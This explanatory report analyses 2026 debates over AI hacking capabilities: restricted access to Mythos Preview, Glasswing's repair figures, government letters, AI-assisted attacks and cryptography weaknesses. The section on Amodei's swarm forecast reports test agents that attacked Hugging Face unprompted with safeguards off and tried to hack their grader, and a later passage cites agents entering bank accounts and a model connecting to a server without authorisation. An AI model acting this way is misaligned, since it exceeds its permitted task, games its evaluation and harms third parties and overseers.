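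Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished between finding a flaw and building an attack that uses it. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend at building attacks, but could not tell how much of the improvement in finding flaws came from the model. The number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but the partners also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on looking for flaws, and older models with that budget might have found many of the same ones.

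This is a stronger argument for restricting the model than for calling it unique. Attackers need a working attack, whereas defenders often need only to know where the flaw is. Defenders without Mythos Preview could therefore do much of their work with other models, while attackers without it lacked help with building working attacks, where it was furthest ahead. Defenders without it still lost something, because a model that can build an attack can also check that a suspected flaw is real, which saves time on false alarms.

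### Tests without defenders

Another doubt was that nobody had been defending the simulated company network that Mythos Preview took over in the AI Security Institute's tests. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* noted that the model also faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and declined to conclude that it could attack a well-defended system.

The objection is correct about the simulated network, but much of Anthropic's evidence came from real software. Flaws in Firefox, for example, exist whether or not anyone is monitoring the network. A test without defenders may also be a fair guide to how an attack would go against a small firm that has none.

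Sceptics also pointed to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had put on general sale and which matched Mythos Preview on several tests without causing a catastrophe. The scores were similar partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and because some tests had become too easy to distinguish the two models. A few weeks without incident after a release are also weak evidence that a model is safe, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool. By November British officials were reporting a marked rise in AI-driven attacks.

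### The warning as advertising

Stenberg called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt", and the prominent security writer Bruce Schneier called it marketing hype. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that Schneier relied mainly on research by AISLE, a company he apparently advises. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported accusations of fearmongering like those OpenAI had faced over GPT-2. Others found the decision to restrict access reasonable, including the programmer Willison (2026) in his blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

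The announcement was partly an advertisement. In it, Anthropic told every large company that it had the best model for a job they were now anxious about, and gave the price that partners would pay once their credits ran out. The leaked files included plans for a retreat where European chief executives would try unreleased features of Claude. But Anthropic also gave up revenue by not selling the model more widely, though perhaps less than it seems, given how much the model cost to run.

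Anthropic's claims were advertising, but they could still be true. They could be checked against Mozilla's repairs and the British tests, neither of which Anthropic controlled. The sceptics' incentives need the same scrutiny, since AISLE, Semgrep and VulnCheck all sell security products.

### Who gets to defend themselves

Restricting access also gave a few companies an advantage. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis from before mid-May, said that schools, hospitals and utilities without access might move to cloud services run by the large companies that had it. They might well be safer there, but responsibility for everyone's security would then rest with a handful of firms that a private company had chosen.

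Anthropic answered that many other organisations rely on the partners' software, so repairing it reduces the risk for billions of users. This helps hospitals that install their updates, but not those running old systems that no longer receive any.

Most of the first partners were American, and European governments complained that a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. At least one group also got around the restriction, gaining unauthorised access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors.

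Anthropic loosened the restriction in stages. It expanded the programme in early June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*), adding 150 organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In August, it offered the successor model through its code-scanning product (Anthropic, 2026, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). From 6 October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access. The exclusive period therefore lasted between two and six months, depending on the group seeking access.

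### Britain's letters

The British government responded within eight days. On 15 April two ministers published *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter to business leaders. The letter named Mythos and relied on tests by the AI Security Institute, which gave Britain its own evidence in addition to the company's claims.

The ministers asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic government-backed security certificate, and sign up for the National Cyber Security Centre's free advice and warnings. They said they recommended the same precautions against ordinary attacks. The centre's head, Richard Horne, published a similar appeal in the *Financial Times*, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

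The letter said that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months, or about sixfold a year, covered only the length of hacking tasks. The ministers may have had a newer figure.

About a week later the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services. Its letter also cited Mythos and the institute's tests, but called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws, whereas the ministers had written "substantially more capable". The institute's own phrase was "a step up".

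Neither letter created a legal duty. The ministers also mentioned a bill to strengthen the security of critical services, but it was already going through Parliament, so Mythos can't have been the reason for introducing it.

### Washington's change of direction

In March the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. But by May, according to Just Security, several agencies were getting around the ban to test Mythos Preview for defensive purposes. One was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, which also reached agreements with three more companies to evaluate their models before release.

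The administration reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations to Glasswing. If so, officials were helping to decide who could use the model, even though they had passed no rule about it. The expansion in June suggests that the opposition did not last or was not absolute.

In early June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that provided for voluntary testing before release. It restored some of the testing that had been mandatory under President Biden's order, which Trump had revoked. Just Security had reported in May that the White House was considering such an order, and treated this as a sign that the administration's hands-off approach was changing after Mythos. VulnCheck connected the order with the vulnerability reports that were overwhelming software companies and open-source projects. Both accounts suggest that Mythos probably influenced the order,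 though neither quotes an official who said so.

Just Security also predicted that Mythos would give China a reason to negotiate over AI security, perhaps at a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping due on 14 May. Chinese companies had no early access to the model, so their software would stay exposed until they could build or buy something comparable. The motive is plausible, but a forecast can't establish why the two governments talked about AI afterwards, and they also had trade and chips to discuss.

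On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. In December the White House set deadlines for the companies. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

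| Measure in 2026 | Binding on companies? | Was Mythos a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| British ministers' letter, 15 April | No | Yes, the letter names it |
| Ofcom's letter, April | No | Yes, the letter names it |
| US resistance to 70 more partners, spring | Reported pressure | Yes, it concerned access to Mythos |
| US testing agreements, by mid-May | No | Plausible from the timing |
| US executive order, early June | No, testing is voluntary | Likely, but no official has said so |
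| White House accord, 29 September | No | Not established |
| Deadlines for safety teams and auditors, 31 December | No, they carry out the accord | Not established |

The evidence that Mythos prompted the government responses is weaker further down the table, because by September several companies had stronger models and there had been other worrying incidents. This administration's request for outside audits, which California's SB 1047 would have made compulsory, is still notable.

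### What the head start achieved

Outsiders can follow only part of the programme. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source software it scans itself. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that these totals do not include what Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly repairs in its own products.

The figures for May come from the progress report and from a copy of the totals that Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, posted to a security mailing list:

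| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have been repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to have been repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unrepaired flaws tripled between May and November, even though the share repaired doubled. In May Anthropic had said that few flaws had been repaired partly because the usual 90 days had not passed. By November they had passed for everything it had reported in May. Even if all 629 repairs were of flaws reported in May, they would cover only 39% of those reports. Some of the rest were probably not real flaws, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports unchecked at the maintainers' request.

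Critics used a lower figure. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported a count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about. The 217 fixed flaws are about 0.6% of all 37,966 possible flaws, but maintainers had not been told about most of those and so could not have fixed them.

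The 217 is also too low. It counts entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, whereas the 629 includes every reported flaw that Anthropic knows maintainers have released a fix for, even if they never replied. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) itself traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed. A fair figure for the repair rate is therefore 12%, which is still poor.

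A shortage of people slowed the work. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of them, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 findings to maintainers after this review. It sent them another 3,225 without independent review. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, had to check these themselves, and some had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

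Stenberg's experience shows the burden on maintainers. By November curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he discussed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. This is consistent with the 94% figure, which covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed and includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix. Curl is also unusually well checked, so it has fewer flaws left to find and false alarms make up more of the total. Since late October its maintainers have accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because of an "avalanche" of them from all sources.

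Garrity also thought the danger had been exaggerated, since attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, or 0.5%. Just Security puts the usual share at 5% to 6%. But the programme was meant to get flaws repaired before attackers learned of them, so a low share could also mean that it worked. The flaws were also new, and attackers had had little time to use them. Separating these explanations would require comparing the 442 flaws with others of the same age and severity that nobody had reported early.

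The duplicates on Anthropic's list, which Garrity took as a sign of waste, are better evidence of the danger. Anthropic had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries as duplicates, nearly all of them since September. If most of these are flaws that other people had found independently, attackers could have found them too, and Mythos Preview was often not the only way to find them, as Fort had argued.

The head start probably helped the partners most. Mozilla, which had paid staff working on its own code, made 271 repairs to one browser, equal to more than two-fifths of the total for 680 open-source projects. Based on the AI Security Institute's estimate of their lag, open-weight models would have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and November. At the end of that period, about seven in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported had no known repair, and the existing repairs protected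 only people who had installed them.

Access to the best model may have mattered less than having people to make repairs. Anthropic said in May that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That was more than three times as many as the open-source projects had repaired in seven months, though the flaws may have been easier to fix. In April Anthropic had offered 25 times as much in credits for using its model as it gave to the open-source groups that would have to deal with the results. In August it added a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

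## The August 2026 letter on cyber defence and the attacks that followed

On 27 August 2026 more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. By early December there was good evidence that such attacks had become more widespread, but little that they had become more sophisticated. Two weeks after the letter, Dario Amodei published a much more extreme forecast, about AI agents that attack computers without anyone asking them to. His forecast covers the period until September 2027.

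### Who signed, and what they asked for

The signatories of OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* are organisations, not their leaders. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026), the first signatories also included Amazon Web Services, IBM, Visa, Citigroup and many of the largest security companies. More than 200 companies had signed by 1 September, according to *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), a commentary published on the news site CyberScoop.

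The signatories wrote of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, but did not say how long it would last. Models around the world were getting better at hacking, which would help attackers, but the same models already gave defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up for years. Defenders who acted quickly could therefore gain an advantage over attackers. Anthropic had relied on the same idea in Project Glasswing, which covered selected organisations, while the letter applied it to everyone.

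| Group | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Make defence an immediate priority for leaders, fix the most dangerous weaknesses first, demand better security in new products and AI-generated code |
| Security and technology companies | Test defences continuously against the best AI, share intelligence about threats, help essential services install the tools |
| Governments | Fund services that lack staff or money, coordinate responses, widen access to defensive AI, "impose costs on attackers" |
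| AI developers | Provide defenders with models, money and training, make AI agents traceable, share credible assessments of threats |

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) pointed out that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. They proposed measuring progress by how many organisations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether the fixes work, but gave no current figures or targets. The CyberScoop commentary suggested that business customers ask their suppliers the same three questions. This might achieve more than the letter, since a supplier that signed it can hardly object to the questions.

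Recent events gave the warning some support. On 18 August three US agencies had reported that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to explore industrial controllers in sectors including water utilities and manufacturing. CrowdStrike, a security company that signed the letter, found that in the first half of 2026 attackers had adopted 88% of newly published example attacks within 48 hours. Organisations therefore have little time to install a fix, but the figure doesn't measure how much AI contributed or whether attackers had become faster.

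### An arsonist selling fire extinguishers

Security professionals mostly accepted the letter's prediction but doubted its remedy. *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI’s Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense* (Alger, 2026) collected several of their replies. John Gallagher of Viakoo, which secures industrial and internet-connected devices, rejected the idea that defenders have an advantage because they can now find and fix old flaws. In factories and utilities, he said, "the current pace of remediation is glacial". Operators have to plan every shutdown, and a device that doesn't come back online can be enormously expensive. Glasswing's results support him, because flaws had become much easier to find but not to repair.

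Gallagher also suspected that the AI companies wanted publicity, and perhaps wanted to shift liability to the organisations about to be attacked. He said a company that keeps releasing stronger models while warning of disaster within months was "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers".

Chris Hughes of Noma Security noted that many signatories would earn more if businesses made security a priority. He still expected widespread AI-enabled attacks, but thought businesses would change only if regulation or the market gave them a reason to. Aviv Nahum of Above Security concluded that safeguards on individual models would not protect the rest of the internet for long, so defenders should assume attackers have very capable AI.

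These critics have commercial interests too. Gallagher's company works in automated repair of connected devices, the remedy he prefers. But the point about incentives doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because most of the weaknesses named in the letter were old and well known, and earlier appeals had not persuaded organisations to fix them.

Some American officials and politicians made similar demands that autumn, although this does not show that the letter influenced them. The US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, urged organisations to concentrate on security basics and defended a programme that lets businesses help the government deter cybercrime (Geller (2026), *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds pressed the administration to set federal safety standards and require independent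 testing of models (Johnson (2026), *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

The closest official equivalent to the letter came on 17 November, when senators asked the government's AI task force to bring AI developers, security companies and operators of essential services together in a national effort (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They wanted defensive tools to reach hospitals, utilities and small businesses, and noted that organisations can take weeks or months to test and install an available fix.

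### Amodei's forecast of a swarm

Amodei's forecast grew out of an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the company that distributes AI software. The attack happened during a pre-release hacking test, with the software that normally blocks dangerous behaviour switched off, according to *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026).

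Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and they tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. What worried him was a future swarm that met two conditions:

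- It would have greater capabilities than the agents in July.
- It would have "a similar level of misalignment", meaning that it pursued aims its developers had not intended to about the same degree.

Because AI progress was accelerating, he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet, using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that would be hard to remove. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and thought it would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

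*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) dates the essay to 12 September, so the forecast period runs from March to September 2027. By early December, less than three months had passed since the essay, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

The forecast may be hard to judge even then. Like his 2023 warning to the Senate about biological weapons, it concerns what AI could do, so the absence of a takeover would not refute it. He could answer that companies had added guardrails, or that no sufficiently capable swarm had been badly enough misaligned. The forecast would clearly fail only if the best agents of September 2027 were unable to take over the internet, which nobody can test. News reports made the forecast sound simpler. Franzen's opening sentence gave the period as "within half a year", and Sabin's account left out the condition about misalignment.

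Amodei used the forecast to argue for slower development. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

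*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei partly answered this objection in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators by then. Amodei still thought that stopping AI development altogether was neither possible nor desirable.

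### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Security specialists disagreed about whether Amodei's scenario was realistic. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible, because it consists of many separate networks that run on different technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown how it would happen.

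Dhamani's objection is valid against a literal reading. But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel pointed out that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. He thought persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage.

The research chief of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, pointed to the cost of running a swarm. An ordinary botnet runs on its victims' machines for almost nothing, whereas a swarm needs a language model and a lot of computing power. A company that sells access to a model can cut the swarm off, and anyone who runs an open-weight model instead has to pay for the computers.

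This is a good reason to expect limits on criminals who use swarms, but it doesn't cover two cases. The agents in July belonged to OpenAI, so no criminal had to pay for them. Agents could also write ordinary malicious software that spreads without them. Researchers at the security company Calif had already used AI to help build a program that could take over accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and spread to the victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

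### Attacks by people and attacks by AI

The August letter was mainly about misuse, whereas Amodei's swarm would attack without anyone telling it to. Journalists often mentioned the two kinds of threat together. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) introduced the letter by describing models that had escaped from tests and breached several organisations, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) used the attack on Hugging Face as background.

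The danger from criminals using AI and the danger from AI agents acting on their own both depend on how well AI can hack, so a test of that ability is relevant to both. Other evidence applies to only one of them. A wave of attacks by criminals is no reason to think that agents will start attacking by themselves, and an escape during a test does not show that criminals can get hold of the model. Repairing software helps against both dangers. Checking customers' identities can hinder criminals but does nothing about a misaligned agent inside the developer's own laboratory.

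Some cases in the senators' November letter are hard to classify. The letter described AI agents that had entered customers' accounts at major US banks without the banks' permission. Sometimes the banks could not tell whether a customer or a thief had sent the agent. The letter also cited a test in which a Chinese model tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation, though the senators acknowledged that this did not establish malicious intent.

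### The attacks of autumn 2026

People using AI carried out the attacks that officials reported that autumn. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described them on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin reported that the agency had seen a marked rise in these attacks in several sectors since September. The attackers used programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and let it work through an attack. The best known of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

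According to the agency, these programs worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from their failures and cost little to run. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and a typical attacker could already get everything they offered. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

This fits the first half of the August prediction much better than the second. Automation made ordinary attacks more common without making them noticeably cleverer. The programs produced so much suspicious activity that defenders could easily detect them. The evidence is therefore somewhat lopsided, because a careful attacker who used AI quietly might not appear in the agency's records.

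American officials described the same pattern. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, warned that attackers had used Artex and similar programs since at least October against critical sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. It told defenders to look for signs such as the word "artex" in network traffic, so some attackers had evidently left the tool's name in place. The FBI did not say how many attacks there had been, and it named no victims or culprits, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA mentioned only "numerous" automated attacks.

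Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had risen roughly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published a reliable share. The number of reports may also overstate the number of attacks, because a single attack on a supplier that many companies use could produce dozens of reports. The increase is still strong evidence that something had changed in Japan, though it doesn't show the cause as clearly.

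### Twice as many flaws

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been catalogued that year by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

A steady share sounds reassuring, but it means that the number of exploited flaws rose along with the total:

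| | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | Fewer than 50,000 | More than 100,000 |
| Exploited, at 1.4% | Fewer than 700 | More than 1,400 |

If attackers had kept exploiting the same number of flaws, the share exploited would have halved. The true increase could be larger or smaller than in this simple calculation, because 1.4% is a rounded figure and attackers have had little time to use flaws announced in the autumn. Just Security's estimate that attackers usually exploit 5% to 6% of flaws is probably based on a different way of counting, so the two figures can't be used to show a trend.

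In early November, according to Martin, British officials said experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements could be true if attackers mostly got in through old flaws, stolen passwords and badly configured systems. In that case, the number of newly discovered flaws would be a poor measure of the danger, and organisations could install every new fix and still be vulnerable.

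### The PHP flaws

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, 2026, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). News of the flaws leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were repaired, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites.

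Five days later, attackers had succeeded only against decoys, servers that a researcher had left vulnerable to watch for attacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation. In their letter of 17 November, the senators listed the PHP flaws first among their reasons for urgency. They mentioned the websites that had shut down for repairs, but no attack on a real site.

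The precautions may have prevented the attack that people feared, and the case for this is better than usual. People acted before attackers were ready, the fixes blocked that specific attack, and the decoys show that somebody was trying to use it. An organisation that took its site offline for a day also left attackers no site to target that day.

But preparation probably can't explain everything. Suppose 100 million websites used PHP and 95% installed the fix within five days, which would be remarkably fast. Five million would still have been vulnerable, more than enough for a mass attack. Either hosting companies and firewalls protected most of those sites in other ways, or something else held the attackers back. For instance, the flaws may have been hard to exploit on an ordinary server, or criminals may have broken in quietly and waited. The 70% estimate also covers every site that uses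 PHP, whether or not its setup was open to attack.

The best evidence would be a comparison between sites that installed the fix promptly and similar ones that didn't. If the slow ones came to no more harm, the fear was exaggerated. The precautions were sensible either way, because a day of limited access is far less harmful than a compromised website, but without that comparison, the quiet week is weak evidence about whether they were necessary.

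### Whether extreme scenarios are a distraction

In November 2026, Robert Lee argued in the *Financial Times* article *The AI cyber threat is already here* that extreme scenarios distract from present attacks. The events of that autumn support him on what most organisations should do. A hospital that wants to avoid a breach by Artex needs stronger passwords, fewer systems exposed to the internet and prompt repairs, whether or not a swarm could take over the internet by September 2027.

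His argument is less convincing as a criticism of Amodei's essay. Better passwords at hospitals won't change how OpenAI or Anthropic trains and supervises its agents, or how those agents behave. The two warnings call for action by different people, so acting on one doesn't rule out acting on the other, but they do compete for the attention of politicians and the press. An official who has heard that the entire internet might fall may be less concerned about an unpatched server, even though attackers are more likely to get in that way.

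Treating the attacks of autumn 2026 as a guide to future ones is also risky. They were noisy and unoriginal partly because criminals relied on cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access. In tests, the best models were already doing original security research. The autumn attacks therefore show what people could do with the tools they had, but less about what they will do once stronger models become cheap. The NCSC warned that later attacks might be designed for stealth.

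### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret and proves that a software update is genuine, may take the longest to repair. Much of it depends on problems that are easy to create but extremely hard to solve. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, for example, but finding the two primes from their product can be practically impossible. If an AI model finds a faster way to solve such a problem, companies have to replace the methods that rely on it rather than just correct a line of code. This takes years because many products share the same methods. Replacing them also can't protect secret messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

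By early December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

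The companies responded on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Outsiders can't check the assurance that there is no immediate threat, because the details are secret. There are good reasons for that secrecy, but it leaves banks and software companies unsure which of their encryption methods to replace first. Skinner reported that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had warned that AI could threaten existing encryption standards. Skinner also reported that large technology companies then urged organisations to adopt stronger protection sooner. This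 is compatible with the joint statement, because if replacing a method takes years, organisations need to start well before the threat is immediate.

The NSA both protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, so a weakness that nobody else knows about can be an advantage to it as well as a danger. This doesn't show why the NSA asked for a pause, but it is a reason for someone else to judge the request too.

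Shafi Goldwasser, who shared a Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposed slowing the research. In her paper *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she favoured careful disclosure. But she argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause in America would leave the weaknesses for others to find, while the people who design replacements learned nothing more about which methods were safe.

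Her argument depends on how far ahead the two companies are. The AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If the gap in mathematics is similar, a pause would stop being useful long before anyone had replaced the affected methods. If the gap is several years, a pause would be easier to justify, though designers would still need to know what they were replacing and why. In either case, restricting access to the findings addresses the most urgent danger, that a working attack leaks, and lets researchers keep looking for the next weakness.
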